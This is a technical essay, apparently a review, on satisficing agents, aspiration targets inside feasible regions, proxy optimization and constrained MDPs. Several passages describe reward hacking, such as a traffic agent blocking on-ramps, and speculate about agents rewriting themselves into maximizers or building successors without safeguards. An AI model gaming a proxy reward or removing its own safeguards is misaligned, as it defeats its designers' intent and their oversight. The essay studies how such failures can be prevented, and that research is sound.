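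A decline is not inevitable, however. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-n sampling, in which a language model drafts n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. They compare the danger to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the winning answer's score is more likely to be too high. They proved that, under conditions best-of-n satisfies, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n increases, so it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

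The effect of optimizing a proxy depends on where its errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which further optimization becomes useless, and then harmful, as very large errors become more common relative to very good outcomes. An extreme score is therefore most suspect when it is more likely to come from a large error than from real quality.

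Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer method, which picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and made the proxy wrong only at the top of its range. Even with errors in just the top 5 percent, the properly tuned softer method gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Tuning it requires a sample of true scores at least once.

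These experiments come closest to supporting an interior target here, where an average proxy score below the maximum is better. But the benefit also depends on how the agent reaches that average, because an agent that alternated between the top-scoring answer and a terrible one could have the same average.

### Cautious maximizers

Other researchers let the agent keep maximizing but make it stay close to familiar behavior. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a reward function a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is a short total commute, and the two correlate in ordinary traffic. But an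 agent that controls a few cars and maximizes average speed learns to block the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

They proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let r be the correlation, G the gain in proxy reward, and D the chi-squared divergence, which is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true gain is at least (G − √((1 − r²)D))/r. For r = 0.8 and G = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if D = 1 but doesn't guarantee any gain if D = 4. This suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for divergence. The table gives the median true rewards in their experiments, with the best penalty setting for each environment (higher is better).

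| Environment | Base policy | Proxy maximized freely | Proxy with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five environments, free maximization did worse than the base policy and penalized maximization did better. The researchers chose these environments as examples of reward hacking, so the results don't show how common it is. They do show that a maximizer can improve on ordinary behavior when it is penalized. The penalty depends on the policy's distance from familiar behavior, not its distance from the boundary of the feasible region.

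*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that the danger depends on the agent's capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable maximizer of expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. But for any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy allows a sufficiently limited agent to improve on the status quo.

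Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the maximizer itself a reason to be careful. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also considers it possible to receive −L, an enormous loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor (a human operator or a trusted program) takes over. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn what the mentor's strategies achieve.

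They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also proved that if a short enough program can recognize an event, the maximizing part of the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit of program length. The idealized agent is not computable, and because it treats good and bad novelties alike, it may be unable to reach outcomes that no mentor can achieve. It might also build a successor without the safeguard. Novelty brings in a mentor, regardless of position in the feasible region. If the mentors routinely go to a corner of the region, the agent may go there too, but a new, simply described way of hitting a moderate target could cause a mentor to step in.

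## What slack an interior target gives

A target away from the boundary gives an agent two advantages, even if the metrics capture everything people care about. More policies fulfill it, so the agent can choose among them. It also stays within reach if the agent's model is slightly wrong or an episode goes badly, so the agent can correct course. An agent can have a choice of policies without room for correction, or the reverse.

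### Counting the policies that fulfill a goal

The SatisfIA team compares how much choice different goals leave by looking at the dimension of the set of policies that fulfill each one. In the five-action example, a policy is a list of five probabilities that sum to 1, so the set of all policies is four-dimensional. Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, fulfills a maximization goal. An exact target for one metric adds a single equation, so the policies that meet it form a set with one dimension fewer than the full set. If the target is an interval, the set has full dimension and therefore positive volume, so a randomly drawn policy has some chance of fulfilling the goal. The team concludes that even an exact interior target requires a very precise and potentially dangerous policy, and it recommends intervals.

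With d metrics, requiring an exact interior target removes d dimensions from the set of policies instead of one. The policies with expected Total (3,3) form a two-dimensional set, while only one policy achieves (6,3) and only one achieves (6,6).

In the example, the squares of side 2 in the center and the upper right corner both give a set of policies with full dimension, but the central square's set has a much larger volume. If we draw the five probabilities uniformly from all possible lists, the expected Total falls in the central square with probability 11/27, or 41 percent, and in the corner square with probability 4/81, or 5 percent. When the side shrinks to 1, these probabilities drop to 13 percent and 0.3 percent. Shrinking the aspiration set therefore removes a much larger share of the suitable policies in the corner than in the center.

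These volumes depend on how the designers list the actions. Splitting one action into three variants with the same Total changes every percentage without changing anything the metrics measure.

### Entropy as a measure of room

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions. For action probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, which is zero for a deterministic policy and log₂ n if all n actions are equally likely. One measure of the room to choose at a target is the largest entropy of any policy that fulfills it. The table gives this entropy for several targets in the five-action example, along with the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy.

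| Target | Largest entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 2.32 | 5 |
| (4.5,3) | 2.08 | 4.2 |
| (5.4,3) | 1.65 | 3.1 |
| (5.94,3) | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| (6,3) | 1 | 2 |
| (6,6) | 0 | 1 |

At (4.5,3), the policy with the most entropy takes (0,0) and (0,6) with probability 1/12 each, (3,3) with probability 1/6, and (6,0) and (6,6) with probability 1/3 each. An action's probability doubles with every three extra units of the first metric. The policy with the most entropy has this exponential form at any interior target, with factors that depend on the target. Moving the target halfway from the center to the edge lowers the maximum entropy by only 0.24 bits, and moving it the rest of the way lowers it by another 1.08. An agent can therefore keep most of the available entropy without a central target.

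The largest entropy a policy can have while reaching a target is a concave function of that target. Suppose one policy reaches v with entropy h, and another reaches w with entropy k. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the midpoint of v and w. Its entropy is at least (h + k)/2, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. The same argument works for any other mixing proportion. So moving a target straight away from the point where the largest entropy peaks never increases it.

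In a single decision, that point is the return vector of the uniform policy, which is the average of all the actions' Totals. It need not be a geometric center of the region. If the designers add three more actions with Total (6,6), the feasible region is the same square, but the peak moves from (3,3) to (4.125, 4.125). Four actions now have Total (6,6), so an agent with that corner as its target has 2 bits of room, compared with only 1.52 bits at the interior target (1,1). An interior target therefore doesn't always leave more choice than a boundary target, although it always allows a policy that uses every action.

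In longer episodes, the uniform policy may not be the most random one. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one initial action ends the task and the other leads to a second choice between two actions. Choosing uniformly each time gives the three possible paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The most random policy makes the paths equally likely, which requires the agent to continue to the second choice with probability 2/3.

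### Randomizing while meeting a threshold

Security researchers have computed the trade-off between a target and the randomness it permits, because an adversary can exploit a predictable patrol. In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) looked for the most random policy whose expected reward is at least a chosen threshold. They measured randomness by adding up the entropy of the action choice in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. They tested this on ten randomly generated problems, each with 28 to 40 states, representing the flights of an unmanned aircraft.

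The highest possible entropy in these problems averaged 8.89. The aircraft could reach it when the required expected reward was about half of the maximum, but its policy was deterministic when the maximum was required. Between these two levels, entropy rose as the required reward fell. In one example, lowering the expected reward from 28.57 to 25.57 raised the entropy from 4.24 to 6.82.

Paruchuri and colleagues thought their entropy function was neither convex nor concave, which would have made the most random policy hard to compute. They therefore developed faster approximations, one of which came within about 10 percent of the best entropy they found. Savas and colleagues later proved that the original problem is convex, so a standard solver can find its best solution efficiently. Their proof also shows that room to choose is concave over whole episodes, as it is for single decisions.

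Savas and colleagues measured the entropy of the path through the states instead of the entropy of the actions. In a random problem with 200 states, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three unsafe states, and no policy succeeded with probability above 0.75. Lowering the required probability made the path harder to predict. At a requirement of 0.5, an observer needed about twice as many observations to predict the path as with one of the 2006 approximations. But path entropy includes the environment's randomness, so it can be high even if the agent has no choices. Action entropy is therefore the better measure of how much choice the agent has. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the path measure to agents that cannot fully observe their state.

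Another experiment by Savas and colleagues shows that a target on the boundary can still allow varied behavior. A robot in a grid world had to reach its goal with certainty, which put the target on the boundary because success probability was at its maximum. When the robot also had to finish in the minimum expected time of 14 steps, it used only the shortest paths. With an expected time of 60 steps, it used many different routes and still always succeeded. The returns with certain success form a whole face of the feasible region, and raising the expected time moved the target along this face, away from the end where time is shortest.

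More room makes an agent safer only if the agent uses it well. Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is plausible for one choice when harmful actions are rare. The risk accumulates over a long episode, because an agent with a 1 percent chance of picking a harmful action at each step has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one over 100 steps. The security studies don't settle whether random choice is safer, because randomness is useful there for confusing an opponent, whereas people who work next to a robot may prefer it to be predictable.

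Dima and colleagues also treat potential randomness as a hazard. One of their safety criteria favors actions with low disordering potential, which is the largest entropy the agent could give the future course of events, whether deliberately or through a malfunction. If each of the five actions leads to a different final state, the disordering potential at the start is 2.32 bits, the same as the room to choose at (3,3). Having many options leaves more to select from using safety criteria, but it also means a faulty agent could do more things.

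### A margin for errors in the model

An interior target also leaves room for correction if the agent's model is wrong. The agent calculates the feasible region from that model, so an error can make a target look feasible when it is out of reach. A target deep enough inside the estimated region remains feasible despite the error.

To prove this, suppose that every point of the estimated region is within a distance e of the true region, and that a target x is inside the estimated region and more than e from its boundary. If x were not truly feasible, there would be a hyperplane with x on one side and the whole true region on the other, because the true region is convex and closed. Start at x and move slightly more than e directly away from the hyperplane. This point is still in the estimated region, but it is more than e away from every truly feasible point. This contradicts the assumption,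 so x is feasible.

The assumption about e holds if the model's estimate of each policy's return vector is off by at most e. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, describe a simple bound on this error, which they consider loose. Suppose a metric rises by between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most δ for every state and action. The estimated total is then off by at most H²δ. With 10 steps and δ = 0.01, a margin of one unit on a scale from 0 to 10 is enough.

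Suppose the agent in the five-action example believes an action's Total is (6,6), but it is really (5.5, 5.5). The agent's estimates are off by at most 0.71. The target (5,5) is one unit inside the estimated square, which is more than this error, so it must be feasible, whereas (5.8, 5.8) is not feasible. The agent may still miss (5,5), though. If it plans to mix (6,6) with probability 5/6 and (0,0) with probability 1/6, its true expected Total is about (4.58, 4.58). To reach the target, it has to discover the error and raise the first probability to 10/11.

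The margin therefore guarantees that a correction exists, but the agent may not make it. To tolerate an undetected error, the agent needs a different margin, which it gets by aiming for a point at least e inside the aspiration set. Its true return vector is then acceptable even if it misses that point. An exact target has no such margin, even if it is deep in the feasible region.

An exact target in a flat region has no protection of either kind. If the agent believes its only Totals are (0,0), (3,3) and (6,6), but the second metric is always 0.1 higher than it thinks, every target on the estimated diagonal is out of reach. An aspiration set that allows a deviation of 0.1 in the second metric would solve the problem.

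### Strict feasibility and tightened constraints

Researchers have studied the margin inside the acceptable set in detail for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes an expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within given limits. Slater's condition, also called strict feasibility, requires that some policy stays strictly below every limit. The Slater margin is the most room that any policy can leave below all the limits at once. For example, if the only limit is 4 and the lowest expected cost of any policy is 2, the margin is 2.

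We can also write an aspiration of eight to twelve apples as two limits. Its Slater margin is 2 if an expected harvest of ten is feasible. An exact target of ten never has a positive margin, because no policy's expected harvest can be both strictly above and strictly below ten.

An agent that has to learn its environment can protect itself by constraint tightening, which means planning for a stricter limit than the real one. Liu and colleagues replace the limit b by b − Δ and calculate how much reward this costs. Let ζ be the Slater margin. If the agent follows the best policy for the original limit with probability 1 − Δ/ζ and the cheapest policy with probability Δ/ζ, its expected cost is at most

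(1 − Δ/ζ)b + (Δ/ζ)(b − ζ) = b − Δ.

This mixture meets the tighter limit. With rewards of at most 1 per step over H steps, it loses at most (Δ/ζ)H of expected reward, and the best policy for the tighter limit loses no more. For an acceptable loss of ε, they choose Δ = ζε/(2H), so that tightening the limit loses at most ε/2. With H = 10, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, the agent lowers its limit by 0.1 and loses at most 0.5 in expected reward.

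The margin also affects how much data the agent needs. With S states and A actions, Liu and colleagues proved that on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε. If it may not exceed the limit at all, their bound is SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). The second bound is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 25 in the example and would be 100 if the margin were halved. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, obtained the same dependence on ζ for processes judged by their long-run average and proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of 1/ζ² in the worst case.

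An agent that must respect the limits while learning needs to start with a policy it knows is safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) builds on a method that mixes this policy with a less familiar one. Suppose the limit is 4 and the less familiar policy might have a cost as high as 6. If the safe policy has a cost of 2, the agent can try the less familiar one half the time and keep its expected cost at or below 4. If the safe policy has a cost of 3.9, the agent can do so less than 5 percent of the time, so it learns slowly.

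Zuo and Stradi therefore have the agent look for a safer policy before it tries to perform well. Let d be the known policy's margin and ρ the largest possible margin. Over T episodes, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy that respects the limits is on the order of √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), again up to logarithmic factors. No safe algorithm can improve on this dependence. The effect of a small d fades as T grows, but a small ρ slows learning throughout.

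A positive margin is unnecessary if small violations are acceptable. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, handle problems where no policy is strictly feasible. When the costs follow a fixed distribution, the total loss and total violation over T episodes both grow roughly as √T, so the average violation per episode approaches zero.

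These results favor keeping away from the edge of the acceptable set, which is different from the edge of the feasible region. The agents in these studies still maximize reward under the tightened limit, so their ideal policy is on the boundary of the feasible region when reward and cost are the two metrics. The Slater margin comes from an extreme policy, the one with the lowest cost.

### When the margin matters

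If the model is correct and only expected Totals count, an agent doesn't need room for correction, because the guarantee of Dima and colleagues also covers targets on the boundary. That room matters when the model is wrong or when people care about the Total that actually occurs.

Suppose an agent has two days to add apples to a well-stocked pantry and can pick up to three a day. Overnight, a neighbor either brings one apple or takes one, with equal probability. The expected Total can be anything from 0 to 6. For a target of 6, the agent must pick three apples each day, and the Total is either 5 or 7. For a target of 3, it can pick two apples on the first day, then none if the neighbor brought one or two if the neighbor took one. The Total is then always 3. The agent can hit any whole-number target from 1 to 5 exactly by adjusting in this way, so the target has to be at least as far from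 either end as the largest surprise, which here is one apple. If the neighbor came after the second day, the agent couldn't correct for the change with any target.

An agent whose task specifies only the expected Total has no reason to make this correction. It can also fulfill a target of 3 by always picking two apples on the first day and one on the second, whatever the neighbor does, which gives a Total of 2 or 4. Its designers have to add a preference for low variance to get the correction. Dima and colleagues list low variance among the criteria for choosing between fulfilling policies.

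## What counts as the middle of the region

In the five-action example, (3,3) is the middle of the square by any reasonable definition. Most feasible regions are less symmetrical, and several different points could then be called the middle. Four definitions are common for a polytope:

- The vertex average is the mean of the corners.
- The centroid is the mean of all the points in the region. A flat plate cut to the region's shape would balance there.
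- The Chebyshev center is the center of the largest ball that fits inside the region, which makes it the point farthest from the boundary.
- The analytic center is the point with the largest product of gaps b − w·x, with one gap for each inequality w·x ≤ b that defines the region.

In *Minkowski Centers via Robust Optimization*, den Hertog, Pauphilet and Soali (2023) warn that some authors use "Chebyshev center" for the center of the smallest ball that contains the region. That point can be on the boundary.

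### A triangle with a corner cut off

Suppose an agent can reach any point in the triangle with corners (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6). If it turns out that the first metric cannot exceed 5, the triangle loses its right corner, which is less than 3 percent of its area. The region's new corners are (0,0), (5,0), (5,1) and (0,6).

| Center | Triangle | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex average | (2, 2) | (2.5, 1.75) |
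| Centroid | (2, 2) | (1.90, 2.05) |
| Chebyshev center | (1.76, 1.76) | (1.76, 1.76) |
| Analytic center | (2, 2) | (1.40, 2.30) |

The vertex average moves toward the cut because the cut replaces one corner with two. A smaller cut would move it even further. With a limit of 5.999 on the first metric, the region is almost unchanged, but the vertex average is at about (3, 1.5).

The analytic center moves the other way, because the new limit multiplies the product by a factor that grows as the first metric falls. It would move even if the limit excluded nothing. The first metric is already at most 6 throughout the triangle, but adding this inequality to the list moves the analytic center from (2, 2) to (1.5, 2.25), and listing it nine times moves the center to (0.5, 2.75). Den Hertog and colleagues point out that redundant inequalities can push the analytic center arbitrarily close to the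 boundary.

The Chebyshev center does not move because the largest inscribed ball doesn't reach the missing corner. The centroid moves only slightly because the missing area is small. On any line through the centroid, the distance to the boundary in either direction is always at least 1/(d + 1) of the line's length inside the region, or a third with two metrics. Den Hertog and colleagues show that Chebyshev and analytic centers can violate this bound. The vertex average can too, since repeatedly cutting the same corner adds vertices there and pulls the average toward them.

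The Minkowski center, which the paper proposes, does satisfy the bound. Suppose we reflect every feasible point through a candidate center and multiply its distance from that center by a factor λ. The Minkowski center is the candidate that allows the largest λ while keeping every reflected point in the region. If m inequalities define the region, finding this center takes m + 1 linear programs (problems of maximizing a weighted sum under linear conditions). In the cut triangle, it is at about (1.76, 2.12), close to the centroid.

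### Which center the algorithm uses

Dima and colleagues use the vertex average as the center of both aspiration sets and the simplices that their algorithm substitutes for feasible regions. They say the analytic center, the centroid or the Chebyshev center would also work as the reference point of an aspiration set. Their guarantee holds for any point in the set, so it doesn't depend on which center is used. But the centers can be far apart, so the choice may still affect what the agent does.

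The vertex average and the centroid of a simplex always coincide, and the analytic center coincides with them if each face is listed once, as in the triangle before the cut. The same three centers also coincide if the aspiration set is a box, with a separate range for each metric. The Chebyshev center of a box may not be unique. In a 2 by 6 rectangle, for example, the largest ball that fits has radius 1 and can slide along the middle.

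The vertex average is easy to compute from a list of corners. Elbassioni and Tiwary (2008) proved in *On Computing the Vertex Centroid of a Polyhedron* that computing it from a list of inequalities is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. Their proof uses the polytope as the base of a pyramid, with the base at height 1 and the apex at height 0. If the base has n corners, the pyramid's vertex average is at height n/(n + 1), so computing that average also gives the number of corners, and counting corners was already known to be #P-hard. Computing the centroid exactly is #P-hard too, but averaging random points from the region approximates it well. Elbassioni and Tiwary knew of no similarly efficient approximation for the vertex average.

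The algorithm of Dima and colleagues avoids this difficulty by storing both the corners and the inequalities of each aspiration set. In their proof of its running time, the agent finds the center by solving a linear program in d + 1 variables, which is odd because averaging known corners doesn't need one. The standard linear program for the Chebyshev center also has d + 1 variables, one for each coordinate and one for the radius.

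### Euros and cents

If the two metrics of the original triangle are apples and euros, three of the centers are at two apples and two euros, and the Chebyshev center is at 1.76 of each. If the designers count money in cents instead, the corners become (0,0), (6,0) and (0,600). The largest ball that fits inside has a radius of 2.985, so the Chebyshev center is at 2.985 apples and 2.985 cents. In the old units that is about (2.99, 0.03), almost on the edge of the triangle.

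The other three centers still correspond to two apples and two euros. Rescaling a metric rescales averages equally, and it multiplies the product of the gaps by a constant, which doesn't change where the product is largest. The Chebyshev center moves because a ball in apples and cents is a very flat ellipse in apples and euros. It can also move if the designers replace the metrics with combinations of them, such as apples and total fruit instead of apples and oranges.

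Dima and colleagues note that such changes don't affect their method, except in the search for reference policies and a few safety criteria such as total variance. This would no longer be true if the method used the Chebyshev center instead of the vertex average.

Designers can use the dependence on units to account for model error, though. The Chebyshev center is the target with the largest margin against an error in any direction. In the original triangle this margin is 1.76, compared with 1.41 at (2,2). If the agent's model is about as likely to be wrong by one apple as by ten cents, the designers can measure money in units of ten cents so that the Chebyshev center gives the best protection. If they know nothing about the errors, they can at least divide each metric by its feasible range, so that it doesn't matter whether money is measured in euros or cents.

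### Depth

To say how central a target is, one can measure its depth. A point has depth e if shrinking the region by a fraction e about its center would put the point on the edge. The boundary has depth 0 and the center has depth 1. If c is the center and the inequalities wᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ define the region, the depth of x is the smallest of the ratios

(bᵢ − wᵢ·x)/(bᵢ − wᵢ·c).

Each ratio is the gap at x divided by the gap at the center. In the five-action square, the target (4.5,3) has depth 0.5, (5.4,3) has depth 0.2, and (5.94,3) has depth 0.02.

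Unlike distance from the boundary, depth stays the same when the units change, as long as the choice of center doesn't depend on the units. Depth still varies with the center used. In the cut triangle, the point (1,1) has depth 0.40 relative to the vertex average but 0.57 relative to the Chebyshev center.

Depth also gives a lower limit on a point's distance from the boundary. If a ball of radius r around the center fits inside the region, a point of depth e is at least e·r from the boundary. The agent can compare e·r with the error of its model to check whether a target is safely feasible.

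### Many metrics

Shrinking a region by a fraction e multiplies its length in every direction by 1 − e, so with d metrics it multiplies the volume by (1 − e)^d. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *High-Dimensional Spaces (1)* (2019) sketch a proof by dividing the region into tiny cubes, each of whose volumes is multiplied by this factor. A fraction (1 − e)^d of the region's volume therefore has a depth greater than e.

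With one metric, 90 percent of the feasible region is deeper than 0.1. That share falls to 81 percent with two metrics and 43 percent with eight. With d metrics, the average depth of a point drawn uniformly from the region is 1/(d + 1), which is one half for one metric and one ninth for eight. So when there are many metrics, most targets will be near the boundary unless someone places them carefully.

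This assumes that targets are spread evenly over the region, but people's actual wishes may not be. The return vectors of policies needn't be spread evenly either. In the five-action example, the central square of side 2 covers 11 percent of the region's area, but 41 percent of randomly drawn policies have return vectors inside it.

A central target can also look extreme on each metric taken separately. Suppose eight metrics cannot be negative and their sum cannot exceed 9. Each metric can then range from 0 to 9, but the centroid has a value of 1 in all of them. Setting every metric to the midpoint of its range, 4.5, gives a total of 36, which is far outside the region.

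### The middle of a reference simplex

The feasible region may have a huge number of corners, so Dima and colleagues replace it with a reference simplex, whose corners are the return vectors of d + 1 chosen reference policies. Every point in the simplex is feasible, and the guarantee applies if the aspiration set intersects it. However, the middle of the simplex may not be the middle of the region.

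In the five-action example, three corners of the square form a triangle that covers half the region. The triangle (0,0), (6,0), (0,6) has its center at (2,2), and the triangle (6,0), (6,6), (0,6) has its center at (4,4). The center of the square, (3,3), is on the longest side of both triangles, so a target there has depth 1 in the region but depth 0 in either triangle. But the target (5,4) is deeper in the second triangle, where it has depth 1/2, than in the square, where it has depth 1/3.

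Every point in a simplex is a mixture of the reference policies' return vectors in unique proportions, and its depth is d + 1 times the smallest proportion. The proportions are all equal at the center, and at least one is close to zero near a face. In the triangle (0,0), (6,0), (6,6), the target (5,4) has proportions 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so its depth is again 1/2.

A simplex can miss much more of the region when there are many metrics. If the region is a cube, the largest simplex inside it has a third of the cube's volume with three metrics, but only 1/720 with eight. An aspiration set well inside the feasible region may then be completely outside a badly chosen simplex, so the reference policies have to suit the target.

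### Finding the reference policies

Finding the middle of a region requires knowing where its boundary is. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) describe the same difficulty for satisficing in general in *Satisficing Equilibria*. They argue that it is hard to choose a good, attainable aspiration level without first identifying the optimal solutions, which satisficing was supposed to avoid. With one metric, the middle is halfway between the lowest and highest expected Totals, so the agent has to compute a minimizing and a maximizing policy, the same two reference policies that Dima and colleagues suggest for this case. With several metrics, the agent needs the region's corners to compute the vertex average, or its faces to compute the Chebyshev or analytic center.

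Without locating the region's boundary, an agent can still find an interior point, such as the return vector of the uniform policy, but it can't tell how far that point is from the boundary.

With more than one metric, the search of Dima and colleagues doesn't look for the middle at all. It starts from any feasible point x in the aspiration set and looks for d + 1 deterministic policies whose return vectors surround x:

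1. Pick a direction, for example at random.
2. Work backwards from the end of the episode. In each state, compare the expected future Total of each action with a share of x proportional to the time left, and pick the action for which the difference points most nearly in the chosen direction.
3. Once there are at least d + 1 such policies, use a linear program to check whether x is a mixture of their return vectors. If it is, keep d + 1 policies that suffice and stop.
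4. Otherwise, take the average of the directions that lead from the return vectors found so far to x, and repeat from step 2. This sends the search to the far side of x, where a return vector is still missing.

Step 2 compares angles and ignores lengths. If the chosen direction is (1,0), the search ranks a difference of (1,0) above one of (10,1), so a reference policy may be well short of the boundary. Angles also depend on units. When money is measured in cents, it largely determines almost every angle, and the search may find a different simplex with a different middle, even though the vertex average of any given simplex does not change with the units.

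Dima and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that the number of policies the search has to try grows in proportion to d. If the return vectors lay in uniformly random directions from x, the expected number would be exactly 2d + 1. With one metric, for example, the agent needs one policy above the target and one below. If each new policy is equally likely to be on either side, this takes three attempts on average.

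They tested the conjecture in random tree-shaped environments with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. Each step changed every metric by a random amount between 0 and 1, and the target was 5 in every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics, d, from one to eight. The average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, so with eight metrics the search tried fewer than 17 policies on average, a tiny fraction of those possible.

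The target in this test was near the middle of the region. Ten steps that each add 0.5 on average give a Total of about 5, roughly what the uniform policy achieves. The test therefore doesn't show how the search performs near the boundary, where most policies are on the same side of the target. If only one policy in ten were above a target for a single metric, random attempts would take about ten tries on average instead of three. The directed search should do better, but the researchers did not test it on such targets.

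## Sets that touch the boundary, and the cost of staying inside

An aspiration set can have its center well inside the feasible region and still touch the boundary. In the five-action example, the square in the upper right corner, with both metrics between 4 and 6, has its center at (5,5), one unit from the boundary. But the square also contains (6,6), so an agent that always takes the action that yields this point fulfills the task. Dima and colleagues' guarantee applies equally to every point in the set. To exclude maximizers, every acceptable point that the agent can reach must be in the interior.

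Touching the boundary at a corner matters more than touching it along a face. Suppose we move the square down so that the second metric has to be between 2 and 4. The square now touches the right side of the region from (6,2) to (6,4). An agent that maximizes the first metric misses this set if it always takes (6,0) or always takes (6,6). To fulfill the task, it has to randomize between the two actions, taking each with probability at least 1/3.

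### Satisficers

If a satisficer's goal is an expected Total of at least e, its aspiration interval runs from e to the highest feasible value. The interval's upper end is always on the boundary, but its midpoint is in the interior unless e is the maximum.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) bases the objection mentioned at the beginning on this upper end. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, so it also reaches the threshold if it takes over the satisficer's strategy. When that strategy is complicated, a program that can rewrite itself may reach the threshold more easily by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers ban every variant of this self-modification.

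This shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that a satisficer prefers it. Commenters on the post objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that changing satisfies the goal just as well. The outcome then depends on how the agent chooses between acceptable plans, which the interval doesn't determine.

The commenter BruceyB described a case where the satisficer does have to change. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines, she gets 10. A satisficer that judges each move separately accepts the 9, so Sally's expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will decline the 9, and her expected prize is 9.

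The example works because Sally's threshold of 9 is at the edge of what she can achieve. Her expected prize can be anything from 8.5 to 9, so only a maximizing policy reaches her threshold. If she wanted 8.75, she could decline the first offer half the time. With either target, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she updated her aspiration after the toss, as the agent of Dima and colleagues does. A target of 9 before the toss would become 10 after a win, and 8.75 would become 9.5.

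Another commenter pointed out that a threshold on the expected number of paperclips permits absurd gambles. A chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is above Sally's threshold. An agent that values no outcome at more than 9 paperclips would reject this gamble. But 9 is then the highest value it can achieve, so a target of 9 is on the boundary again. Armstrong calls such an agent a maximizer with a bounded utility function and expects it to count its paperclips obsessively. With a threshold of 8.9, the agent would not need the extra counting but could still do it.

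A third objection was that an agent with several thresholds cannot simply maximize one quantity. Suppose the feasible region is the triangle with corners (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6), and the task requires at least 2 in each metric. Maximizing the first metric gives (6,0), which fails. However, a weaker form of Armstrong's argument still applies. Start from any return vector that meets all the thresholds and raise one metric as far as possible while holding the others fixed. This gives a boundary point that still meets every threshold, so some maximizer fulfills the task. In the triangle, one such maximizer weights the two metrics equally and mixes (6,0) with (0,6), giving each a probability of at least 1/3.

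An upper limit below the maximum blocks the argument. In the later post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer", which has both a lower and an upper bound. He doesn't consider the design useful in itself and says only that it doesn't turn into a maximizer directly. It might still do so indirectly. For example, an agent that wants between eight and twelve apples in expectation could build a machine that harvests ten thousand and switch it on with probability 1/1000.

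### Probabilities of events

Dima and colleagues also consider goals that consist entirely of probabilities. Each of k wanted events must have a probability of at least α, and each of the other d − k events, which are unwanted, must have a probability of at most β. The aspiration set is then

[α, 1]ᵏ × [0, β]ᵈ⁻ᵏ.

The events may overlap or depend on each other, as long as some policy meets all the requirements together. The delivery robot from the beginning has this type of goal.

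If such a goal can be met at all, a maximizer can also meet it. The ideal return vector gives every wanted event a probability of 1 and every unwanted event a probability of 0. Every point on the straight line from a feasible, acceptable return vector to the ideal is also acceptable. If the line leaves the feasible region, it crosses the boundary at an acceptable point. Otherwise, the ideal itself is feasible, and it must be on the boundary because no probability can go above 1 or below 0. The instructions therefore allow a robot to ransack the house to raise its chance of delivery very slightly, although they give it no reason to do so.

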